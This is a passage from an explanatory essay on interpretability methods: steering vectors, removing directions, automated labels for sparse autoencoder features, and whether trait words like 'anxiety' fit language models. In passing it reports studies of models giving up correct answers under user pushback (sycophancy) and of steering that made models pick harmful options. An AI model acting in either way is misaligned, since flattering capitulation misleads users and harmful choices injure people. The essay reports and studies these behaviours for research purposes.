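The best direction for reading a concept also tends to differ from the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment and found that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Directions closer to the difference in means worked better for steering. As with Frising and Balcells' two "extraversion" vectors, evidence for one direction is not evidence for the other.

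### A route the model does not normally take

A single vector can pass both tests and still be misleading. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation rises with anxious text but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate is zero for all ordinary text, but a high value would make the model hedge. The projection on (1, 1) then rises with anxious text because of the first coordinate, and adding (1, 1) causes hedging because of the second. In ordinary use, anxiety never affects hedging through this direction.

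Difference-in-means would not produce (1, 1) here, because anxious and calm texts have the same second coordinate, but a search for the direction with the strongest steering effect might find it. Something similar happens in real networks. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) cites earlier work showing that replacing part of an activation can affect the output through unintended pathways.

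*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could. This alone is not very worrying, because such an activation may be extremely close to one that a prompt can produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives better evidence of a problem. In its experiments, ordinary activations lay near a curved surface. Steering along that surface kept the model's outputs close to its normal ones, while steering in a straight line, the usual method, moved them far away.

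The strength of the steering also matters. In *The Pain Axis*, steering made models choose harmful options over harmless ones. The pain direction was also active without steering in 140 conversations in which users insulted, manipulated or dismissed the model. In 560 choices during those conversations, the model never pressed a button whose only effect was harm. *The Pain Axis* notes that pressing the button is an extreme option and that milder effects are possible. Still, steering that pushes a projection far beyond its usual range may reveal behavior the model is capable of without showing what the direction normally does.

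### Changed tone or changed trait?

In most studies, another language model judges whether steered text shows more of the trait. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that researchers know too little about how reliably these judges evaluate steering.

Judges often agree with people, though. In *PERSONA*, the main judge's trait scores correlated with ratings by three human experts at 0.91 on average. This is good evidence that the text sounded different. But the experts and the judge read the same text, and a model can sound anxious while taking the same risks as it did before steering.

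In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated steered text for six emotions and for comprehensibility. The intended emotion had a large effect on their ratings of joy and fear, so steering did change the tone they perceived. But steering strength was more closely related to comprehensibility than to any emotion rating. Researchers need to distinguish a stronger trait from worse writing, especially at high steering strengths.

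When *The Personality Illusion* (2025) told models to adopt a personality, their questionnaire answers changed to match, but their behaviour in tasks did not consistently change. That study did not use steering, but adding an "anxious" direction might work in the same way, by making the model play an anxious character. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no activation steering method achieved a better balance between hitting the target and avoiding side effects than simple prompting. The success of the prompt "be anxious" would not prove that a model has an anxious disposition, and the success of steering may not prove it either.

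Measures that depend less on tone can help. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) adapted six such measures from research on human emotion, including tests of memory and of how the model interprets situations.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if steering changes the trait and not just the tone, it may not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering results alone never can. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the third has no effect on later layers. Adding (1, 0, 0) then produces the same text as adding (1, 0, 5), although the cosine between these vectors is 1/√26, or about 0.2. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) also steer identically, although their cosine is −0.6.

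The general argument uses a linear approximation. For a small steering strength α, adding α*v* changes the model's output scores by about α*Jv*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each score responds to each coordinate. If *Jv*₀ = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

and *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. Testing more prompts helps only if some of them make later layers respond to *v*₀.

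The argument depends on whether such directions exist. A model has far more output scores than activation coordinates, so *J* could in principle respond at least a little to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the response to most directions is negligible. They estimate that 57 of 4,096 dimensions matter in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, they base these estimates on how the activations vary, which can differ from how later layers respond to them. In the hedging example, the second coordinate never varied in ordinary text but had a strong effect when a researcher changed it.

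They tested five traits in these two models: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to the trait scores. In one comparison, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had statistically similar effects. This would be striking only if both had clearly changed the trait, because two vectors that do nothing also have similar effects. The paper doesn't give an effect size for any trait comparing steering with no steering. It only plots scores at several steering strengths, starting from zero, and reports how far the output scores moved.

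An earlier version of the paper, which tested formality, politeness and humour, gives more reason for doubt. Perpendicular vectors alone scored 96% to 102% as high as the steering vector. If the paper's argument is right, a vector without the effective part should have much less effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret these figures as evidence of equivalence, and attribute those above 100% to scores near the top of the scale. A simpler explanation is that the text would have scored about the same without any steering.

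In Qwen, the perpendicular vector also changed the output scores about as much as steering did, so it did affect later layers. Its effects may just have had no consistent relation to the trait.

Other studies support the conclusion better. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors that taught a model what a code name stood for, for example that "City 12345" was London. Vectors trained from different random starting points had low cosine similarity to each other. Subtracting the code name's activation from the real name's gave another vector, which also worked well in early layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven kinds of prompt on 36 behaviour datasets and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

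Steering is still informative. In the three-coordinate example, all the equivalent vectors share their first two coordinates, the part that later layers read. A researcher can fairly claim that the model's behaviour responds to that part.

The rest of the vector matters when someone uses the vector as a measure. Suppose two texts have activations (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Their projections on (1, 0, 0) are 2 and 0, but their projections on (1, 0, 5) are about 0.4 and 2.0. As steering vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, but they rank the texts in opposite orders. A successful steering experiment therefore does not show that projections on the same vector measure the trait.

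### Removing a direction

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. To remove a direction *v* of length 1, researchers replace each activation *h* with *h* − (*h · v*)*v*, which has no component along *v*.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, the form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models factual questions and then pushed back, with objections such as "Are you certain about that?" or an appeal to an expert. They found the direction by difference-in-means, comparing activations just before the model gave in with those just before it held firm. They made this comparison within each question so that the direction would not simply separate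 hard questions from easy ones.

Before collecting data, the researchers decided that a direction was usable only if it predicted capitulation on new questions with a score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. No model below 7 billion parameters had a direction that met this threshold. The researchers then removed the direction in three models.

| Model | Prediction score | Correct answers reversed before removal | Change after removal, in percentage points (95% interval) |
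|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions predicted capitulation better than directions from shuffled labels, so researchers who tested only for statistical significance could have reported all three. But only removing the strongest direction had a detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction predicts, rather than whether its prediction is statistically significant, indicates whether it affects the model's behavior.

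The conclusion is plausible, but three results from three different models can't establish it, because something else about Qwen2.5-7B could explain the difference. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is inconclusive, since its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points. Llama's interval excludes that drop, so its direction does seem to matter less. The researchers used the weak direction in the smaller Qwen model as a control, but removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a closer comparison.

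The name also needs some caution. Each question appeared only once with each kind of pushback, so every comparison between giving in and holding firm also compared two kinds of pushback. The direction could therefore partly reflect the user's wording. The researchers also built a separate direction for each kind of pushback, and these all pointed at least somewhat the same way, so wording is less likely to be the main explanation. Qwen2.5-7B still gave in in about three quarters of the original cases after the researchers removed the direction, so the direction is at most part of the mechanism. They did not try adding the direction, which should make the model give in more often.

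If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, that result is also hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing a probe's direction does not remove the information the probe read. If two coordinates both predict capitulation, removing one leaves the other. The paper recommends training a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still predicts capitulation, the experiment has not tested whether the model's behavior depends on that information.

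### When steering works across inputs

The average effect of a steering vector can hide that it shifts most replies towards a trait but may leave some unchanged and push others the opposite way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* studied why this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found two properties of the training examples that predict how reliably a behaviour can be steered.

One property is how well the individual examples agree with the average. Suppose two pairs of prompts give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. The differences (1, 5) and (3, −5) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.20 and 0.51. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second, neither pair's difference points in close to the same direction as the vector. The other property is how far apart the positive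 and negative examples lie along the vector, compared with the spread within each group.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's preference between multiple-choice answers, and at 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the recovered direction matched the true one. Reliable steering may therefore be a sign that the examples share a clean direction, though the results for real models are only correlations and don't cover open-ended text.

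Researchers can use these measures to spot vectors that probably won't work, but the measures don't test whether a vector's name is accurate. If the anxious and calm examples also differ in grammatical person, as in the first section's toy model, they can agree closely and separate well, and the vector may then reliably steer the model towards writing "I". The measures don't always predict steering either, since the Llama role vectors passed geometric tests but steered weakly.

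### A test for a causal name

Suppose a team wants to show that an "anxious" direction makes a model more careful when the stakes are high. The team writes pairs of coding tasks that differ only in their stakes, such as one set in a practice exercise and one in a hospital's live database. Before steering, the team lists the behaviours that should change, such as running tests and asking for confirmation, and those that should not, such as formality and accuracy on trivia.

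The team would first test the model without steering. High stakes should raise both the projection and the careful behaviours. This would test what normally causes the projection to rise, which steering can't show. Borsboom and colleagues consider that causal link essential to validity.

Next, it would add the direction in the low-stakes tasks, shifting activations no further than high stakes do naturally. The listed behaviours should increase more than they do with any of a large set of random directions, or with directions for related concepts such as uncertainty and obedience. Subtracting the direction should reduce these behaviours.

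The most informative step combines the two. In each high-stakes task, the team replaces the activation's projection on the direction with its value from the matching low-stakes task and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model becomes less careful, some of the effect of high stakes probably passes through the direction. But the change in behaviour could also come from creating an activation that never occurs in ordinary text. In the hedging example, an anxious text might have the activation (1, 0), and setting its projection on (1, 1) to zero gives (0.5, −0.5), where the second coordinate has a value never found in ordinary text. The team would have to check that the altered activations still resemble ordinary ones, and repeat the experiment with new topics and with directions from differently worded prompts.

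If the result is negative, the team must show that its method could have found an effect. Reblitz-Richardson recommends testing the method on a known effect and calculating in advance how many examples the experiment needs. A model that already runs its tests 98% of the time has almost no room to become more careful, and intervening in a layer after the model has made its decision may change nothing.

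A direction that passed these tests would carry part of the effect that high stakes have on how carefully the model works, in that model and for those tasks. "Caution" would describe this direction as well as "anxiety" does. To justify calling it "anxiety", the team would need predictions that follow from anxiety but not from caution, for example that adding the direction also makes the model read an ambiguous message from a colleague as a threat.

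## Can labels written from examples be trusted?

Naming a direction "caution" or "anxiety" raises an old problem in AI. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that programmers give to parts of a program after the abilities they hope those parts have. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his main example, a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". The researcher thereby assumes what he was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

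*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a HAPPINESS node to a STATE-OF-MIND node. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program contains only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". The essay adds that if someone replaced all the English names, nobody could work out from the program what they had been.

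Features and trait directions do better on this test, because their activations and effects remain without the name. But the test is still useful. If we rename the "guilt and shame" feature from Anthropic's system card to G0034, the finding is that G0034 responded to words like "dishonest", which may be worth investigating but no longer suggests that the model felt guilty.

### How a feature gets its label

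Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe the standard procedure for having a language model label autoencoder features:

1. Run the model and the autoencoder on a large collection of text, and record each feature's activation at every token.
2. For one feature, collect passages that activate it, usually including those with the highest activation, and mark the tokens where it was active.
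3. Ask a language model to summarise what the passages have in common. The summary becomes the label.
4. Optionally, give a language model the label and some new passages, and score how well it predicts the feature's activation.

The last step has several versions. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the activation at each token. In detection, it only decides whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether marked tokens fit the label.

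*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, uses a form of detection with 14 passages per feature. Two have the highest activations, two come from a draw that favours high activations, and ten are random. If the random passages are all inactive, a judge who always answers "inactive" is right about ten of the 14, or 71%, so an accuracy of 80% is only nine percentage points better than giving the same answer every time.

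### Weak activations

The passages that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative of the rest. If a feature is strongly active on panic attacks and weakly active on any mention of an exam, its top ten passages will all be about panic. A monitor that uses the feature in ordinary conversations will mostly detect mentions of exams.

Some researchers therefore sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top-activating passages and five from each quarter of the feature's active range.

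Paulo and Belrose tested whether weaker activations have a recognisable pattern, using an intruder test that needs no label. They looked at four passages that activate a feature at similar strength and one that doesn't, and tried to pick the odd one out. Across 56 features from a small language model, they were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, where guessing would give 20%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found mostly the same features easy or hard (a correlation of 0.84), so language models can run the test on a larger scale.

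In a second version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. It picked out a strong passage among weak ones no more often than chance. If the passages differed only in degree, as severe anxiety differs from mild, the strong one should have stood out too. For some features, a label that fits the strong activations may therefore not fit the weak ones.

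The intruder test needs careful construction. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to a model of protein structure and found that the feature was active somewhere in the supposed intruder in 5.8% of 5,640 trials. The judge was also right more often when the intruder had an unusual number of marked positions (48% against 32%). Even a well-built test can only show that a feature has a pattern; it can't identify the pattern.

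### Near misses and rival descriptions

Several different labels can score well against random passages, because random passages are easy to reject. Suppose a feature responds only to first-person passages about anxiety. A labelling model could reasonably describe its top passages in any of the four ways below. The near misses, which don't activate the feature, are a calm diary entry, an angry diary entry and a third-person story about an anxious man.

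| Label | Errors on 14 ordinary test passages | Errors on the three near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0 | 1 |
| Unpleasant feelings | 0 | 2 |
| Diary entries | 0 | 2 |
| Anxiety in the first person | 0 | 0 |

Only the near misses reveal which label is right.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found mistakes of this kind in machine-written labels for features in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responded to text after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not to "coffee" on its own. A third, labelled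 as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues also ran, in effect, a small test of discriminant validity. One layer had five features with different coffee-related labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, they chose ten terms that should activate its feature in particular. The matching feature had the highest activation for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different steering effects.

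The researchers chose their examples, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are. Some labels held up well. A feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" responded to words like "grief", and steering with it made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" as a sad story. But mistakes about coffee are easy to notice because coffins clearly have nothing to do with it. If a "guilt" feature responded to court verdicts and to apologies for late deliveries, a reader could easily take both as evidence of guilt.

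Researchers can look for near misses automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on up to 50 passages where the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. To compare rival descriptions, *DECODE* (2026) collects three independently written labels for each feature and measures their agreement. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a language-model agent propose, refine and rank several hypotheses. Agreement alone would not have revealed the problem with the "coff" feature's label if none of the passages contained "coffin". To catch such an error, the agent would need to write new passages designed to prove its top-ranked label wrong.

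### What a label's score depends on

A high score may not depend on the label at all. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing scores for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. The language models that scored these labels had an average accuracy of 0.838, where 0.5 is chance. Chen also tested a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth of a passage's 17 tokens is marked. It scored 0.979 because the website had cut the genuine examples so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token, while the false examples almost never had a mark there.

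Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks in the false examples were in random places, the rule would score 0.880, which is not reliably better than the language models. The models also rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The models may well have been judging the labels, but an accuracy of 0.838 doesn't prove that they were.

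Shuffling the labels is a better check. Chen cut passages at random points and had a scoring model predict the activations of 49 features. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when it had labels from other features. The labels therefore contain information, although a correlation of 0.331 explains only about 11% of the variance. Comparing scores between studies is also risky because, according to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that settings such as the choice of text affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does.

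### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models for an earlier study. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 layers. According to the experts' notes, some of these features responded to plural nouns in algebra, others responded to plural nouns in scientific writing, and others helped to predict "are" or "were".

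These numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical set of features. Most of the common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the experts were describing many features of a similar kind. Features in different layers may also deserve the same label if the model carries the same information forward. But 46 of the 106 repeated labels occurred within a single layer, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

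Ordinary scoring can't detect when features share a label. If "plural nouns" predicts one feature well, it will probably predict the other 100 fairly well too, and all of them will get high scores. McCann proposes a test that uses pairs of passages, one that activates only the feature being tested and one that activates only a similar feature. For an "anxiety" feature, the similar features might include sadness, hurry and uncertainty. A judge who has read the label must pick the passage that activates the tested feature. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score, and McCann has not yet tried it.

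### Labels for untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had deliberately tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed the statistical test by chance.

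Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They replaced its weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, so a researcher could have named one of them "sentiment". A simple probe also predicted whether a review was positive better than chance.

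Chance can explain some of this. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated components at the usual 5% threshold, about five will pass. With 300 texts, a correlation of only 0.11 is enough to pass. A random network also converts different words into different activations, so a probe can detect whether a sentence contained "awful" or "wonderful", much as Barenholtz's averaged word vectors did. So the weakest claim, that a direction tracks text about anxiety, can be true of an untrained network.

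Automatic labels have the same weakness. McCann cites Heap and colleagues, who found that labels for autoencoder features from untrained networks scored about as well as labels for features from trained ones. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. Individual labels from a trained model can still be meaningful. Ronge and colleagues' best coffee feature also responded to coffee terms in Japanese, and there is no reason to expect an untrained network to group these with the English words.

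Méloux and colleagues recommend applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and keeping only results that clearly exceed those from the copy. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this test "a very low bar". Like a comparison with random steering vectors, it can't show which of several plausible names is correct.

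### Naming without seeing the label

In a blind naming test, researchers show people the evidence for a name without the name itself and see whether they come up with a similar one. This reverses McDermott's procedure, which removes a name to see what is left. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used this kind of test to check a library of over 33,000 concepts. They had made the library by grouping short descriptions of web pages and other documents and having a language model name the groups.

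For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in its texts. Nine people came up with names for these lists and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They thought so in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people who didn't know where the names came from then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts.

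| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept on a nearby topic | 2.08 |

Raters preferred the language model's name to a human one in about 62% of comparisons. This is good evidence that machine-written names are not just fluent nonsense, but the language model had read the descriptions that made up each group, while the people had only the list of words. The concepts were also groups of texts, not directions that researchers had found in a model. Raters judged only how well a name fitted a list, so "references to coffee" would have done well for a list of coffee words whether or not it predicted anything new.

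The same design could work for trait directions. One group would read passages from across a direction's range, along with some replies steered by it, and name the direction. A second group would use those names to predict which new passages, some of them near misses, activate the direction. For OpenAI's feature #10, such a test could show whether people who know nothing about the study write "toxic persona" or "villain's dialogue", and which name helps the second group predict better.

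### The case for provisional labels

Very few features will ever go through all these tests, and a rough label is often better than none. A researcher can search a million labels for "flattery" in seconds and then examine the results closely, but can't do this if the features are only numbered. Even the shared labels in McCann's data help, because knowing a feature's label narrows 722 possibilities to the equivalent of about seven on average. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that some machine-written labels were wrong, but still listed ready-made labels as a practical advantage of autoencoders.

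Labels can also help people outside research. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that detects machine-written text and explains each verdict by listing the features that contributed most. The system scores how well each label predicts its feature, so it can leave out features with poor labels. A student accused of using AI could respond to a label about repetitive phrasing, but not to "feature 9463". But if the label were wrong, the student would be disputing a reason the detector hadn't used.

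A provisional label is most useful when it includes its limits. In McCann's data, 39 of the 70 features with expert notes had qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", which are lost when a pipeline keeps only the short label. A fuller label for the coffee feature would be "words containing 'coff', layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B". For a guilt feature, it might be "passages about wrongdoing and remorse, judged from the strongest activations only, not tested on the model's own actions". The label "guilt" is enough for an engineer looking for features to investigate, but someone who reports that the feature was active while a model deleted files should give the longer description or just the feature's number.

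## Can a word for human differences describe a model?

Even an accurate label can use a word that doesn't suit a language model. Psychologists developed the Big Five to summarise how people differ, so calling a woman extraverted means she is more outgoing than most people. Someone who had only met one person could not say whether that person was extraverted. Researchers who look for an "extraversion" direction usually study one model at a time, and it is often unclear what they are comparing the model with.

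### Between people and within one person

A pattern in how people differ may not describe how any one of them works. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) uses typing as an example. People who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because good typists are both quick and accurate. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes. In the invented data below, the first number is speed in tens of words per minute and the second is accuracy out of 10.

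| Typist | Slow test | Normal test | Fast test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ben | 3, 7 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Chloe | 5, 9 | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 6, 8 |

Speed and accuracy correlate at +1 across the three typists' averages but at −1 within each typist's tests. Pooling all nine tests gives a correlation of 0.6, which describes neither relationship. A coach who knew only the averages might tell Ana to type faster to become more accurate, but that would make her less accurate.

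Peter Molenaar warned psychologists about this in a 2004 manifesto. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) restates the two conditions under which results carry over from one level to the other. Each person's process must be stable over time, and everyone must follow the same model. The differences between the typists' averages are enough to violate the second condition. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) reports that studies that checked real psychological processes have generally found at least some differences between people.

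The same problem affects the Big Five. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes simulations in which people's behaviour had different structures, varying along one factor in one person and two in another. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well. So finding five factors in a population doesn't show that each person's behaviour varies along those five.

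Their main example is Einstein taking an intelligence test. To continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. His perception, memory and insight all contribute, but none of these steps is "intelligence". The word explains why Einstein scores higher than someone else, which is a fact about two people. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a hidden variable can be a cause only if it acts within a person. Borsboom's 2017 reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, acknowledges that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind hidden-variable models are.

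Comparisons between people can still reveal causes within them. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from such comparisons. They recommend stating a theory precisely enough to work out what it predicts both between people and within them, then testing both predictions.

### What is the population?

Lu and colleagues had a model play 275 roles, which took the place of the people in a study of human differences. The axes they found summarise how those characters differ when that model plays them. But all 275 roles are states of one network, like one actor's performances in 275 plays. The data therefore describe both differences between characters and changes within the network, but not how the network differs from others.

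When applied to models, "trait" can mean a difference between the characters one model plays, a lasting tendency of a single character across conversations, or a difference between networks. A direction that researchers build by contrasting roles is direct evidence only about differences between the characters.

The typing data show how this can mislead. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are characters, the columns are situations of increasing danger, and each pair of numbers is an activation. Chloe is the most anxious character and Ana the least. Subtracting Ana's average from Chloe's gives (6, 8) − (2, 4) = (4, 4), a direction along (1, 1). But as the danger increases, each character's activation moves along (1, −1), perpendicular to that direction. The "anxiety" direction ranks the characters correctly, but each character's reading is the same in safety and in danger, so a monitor that used it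 would miss every change within a conversation.

Researchers can check for this by building one direction from differences between characters and another from changes within a single character. Borsboom and colleagues call a construct "locally homogeneous" if the same dimension describes both the differences between people and the changes within each person. They suggest moods and arousal as candidates. Stable traits are less likely to qualify, because a trait that hardly changes within a person can't explain much of how that person varies. By the same reasoning, "anxious" may be easier than "conscientious" to apply to both kinds of variation in a model. Some trait directions change with the persona a model adopts, which gives researchers a reason to test each character separately.

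Height clearly describes both differences between people and changes within one person. If Einstein put on platform shoes, he could reach the same shelves as a taller person. Steering allows a similar test for models. Researchers could train one version of a model to be more extraverted, then steer the original along the "extraversion" direction until the two seem equally outgoing in ordinary chat. They would then compare them on new tasks, such as planning a party or negotiating a price. If the two versions behaved alike, the direction would describe both the difference between versions and the change within one. If the steered model only used more exclamation marks, "extraversion" would be a misleading name for the direction.

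### Whose trait is it?

Earlier sections distinguished the general concept of anxiety from a state or disposition of "the model itself". That phrase can mean the Assistant, the character a chatbot normally plays, or the network, which can play many other characters. A high "anxiety" reading might also be about someone else in the conversation.

| Possible bearer | What should change the reading | What should not |
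|---|---|---|
| The text | More of the vocabulary and situations of anxiety | Who is anxious |
| A character in a story | That character becoming anxious | Another character becoming anxious |
| The user | Signs that the user is worried | A frightened character in a story the user pasted in |
| The Assistant | Higher stakes in the Assistant's own task | A worried user with a low-stakes request |
| The network | Training that makes all its characters more anxious | A new prompt, once readings are averaged over many characters |

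To test whether a direction tracks anxious wording or a character's anxiety, researchers can use anxious words to describe someone calm, as in "She had never understood why people panicked before exams." The direction would give a high reading here only if it tracked the wording.

Researchers can separate the next three bearers by varying them independently. For example, a user might ask the Assistant to edit a file and summarise a story. The user is either calm or panicking, the story's hero is either calm or panicking, and the file is either a spare copy or the only one. The researchers read the direction just before the Assistant replies in each of the eight versions of the conversation. If the reading rose by an average of 3.0 when the user panicked, 2.5 when the hero panicked, and 0.2 when the file was the only copy, the direction would be a reasonable detector of anxiety in the conversation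 but a poor measure of the Assistant's state.

To tell whether a trait belongs to the Assistant or to the network, researchers have to change the network. If further training makes the Assistant more cautious, they can check whether other characters in the model's stories, such as pirates and detectives, have become more cautious too. If they have, the change probably belongs to the network, but if only the Assistant has changed, it belongs to that character. Some readings seem to depend on the model's current role, since Lampinen and colleagues' "factuality" scores changed with the side the model was arguing.

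Developers usually train the network and the Assistant together, so the two are hard to separate in practice. A trait measured by questionnaire could also belong to something other than these two. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* raises the possibility that survey questions bring out a "survey-taking" persona. The answers would then describe a character that users rarely meet.

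### When does a direction represent a trait?

Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an internal state represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. These criteria can be applied to the claim that an "anxious" direction represents whether a character in a story is anxious, where the task is to continue the story.

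Harding tests for information with a probe. If half the characters are anxious, a reader who knows nothing else about them has one bit of uncertainty about each. The information that the activations *h* carry about anxiety *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty before seeing the activation and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction error on new stories, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If the error is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about anxiety. To test the direction itself, the probe should see only the projection.

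To test whether the model uses the information about anxiety, researchers would remove it, leave the rest of the activation as it was, and check whether the story's continuation gets worse. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract this information, Harding requires the intervention to reduce what is available to every plausible probe, not just the one the researchers trained.

A direction misrepresents something when its reading is wrong and the error affects the output. Suppose a surgeon in a story has trembling hands because the operating theatre is cold. The projection onto the "anxious" direction is high, and the model continues the story as if the surgeon were afraid of making a mistake. If lowering the projection makes the model write about the cold instead, the high projection probably caused the error. This would be better evidence of representation than another hundred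 correct classifications, because the model would be treating the surgeon as anxious when he isn't.

Philosophers disagree about this criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because doing so makes claims about what a model represents less general. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why error needs separate treatment. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so carrying information can't by itself account for a false alarm.

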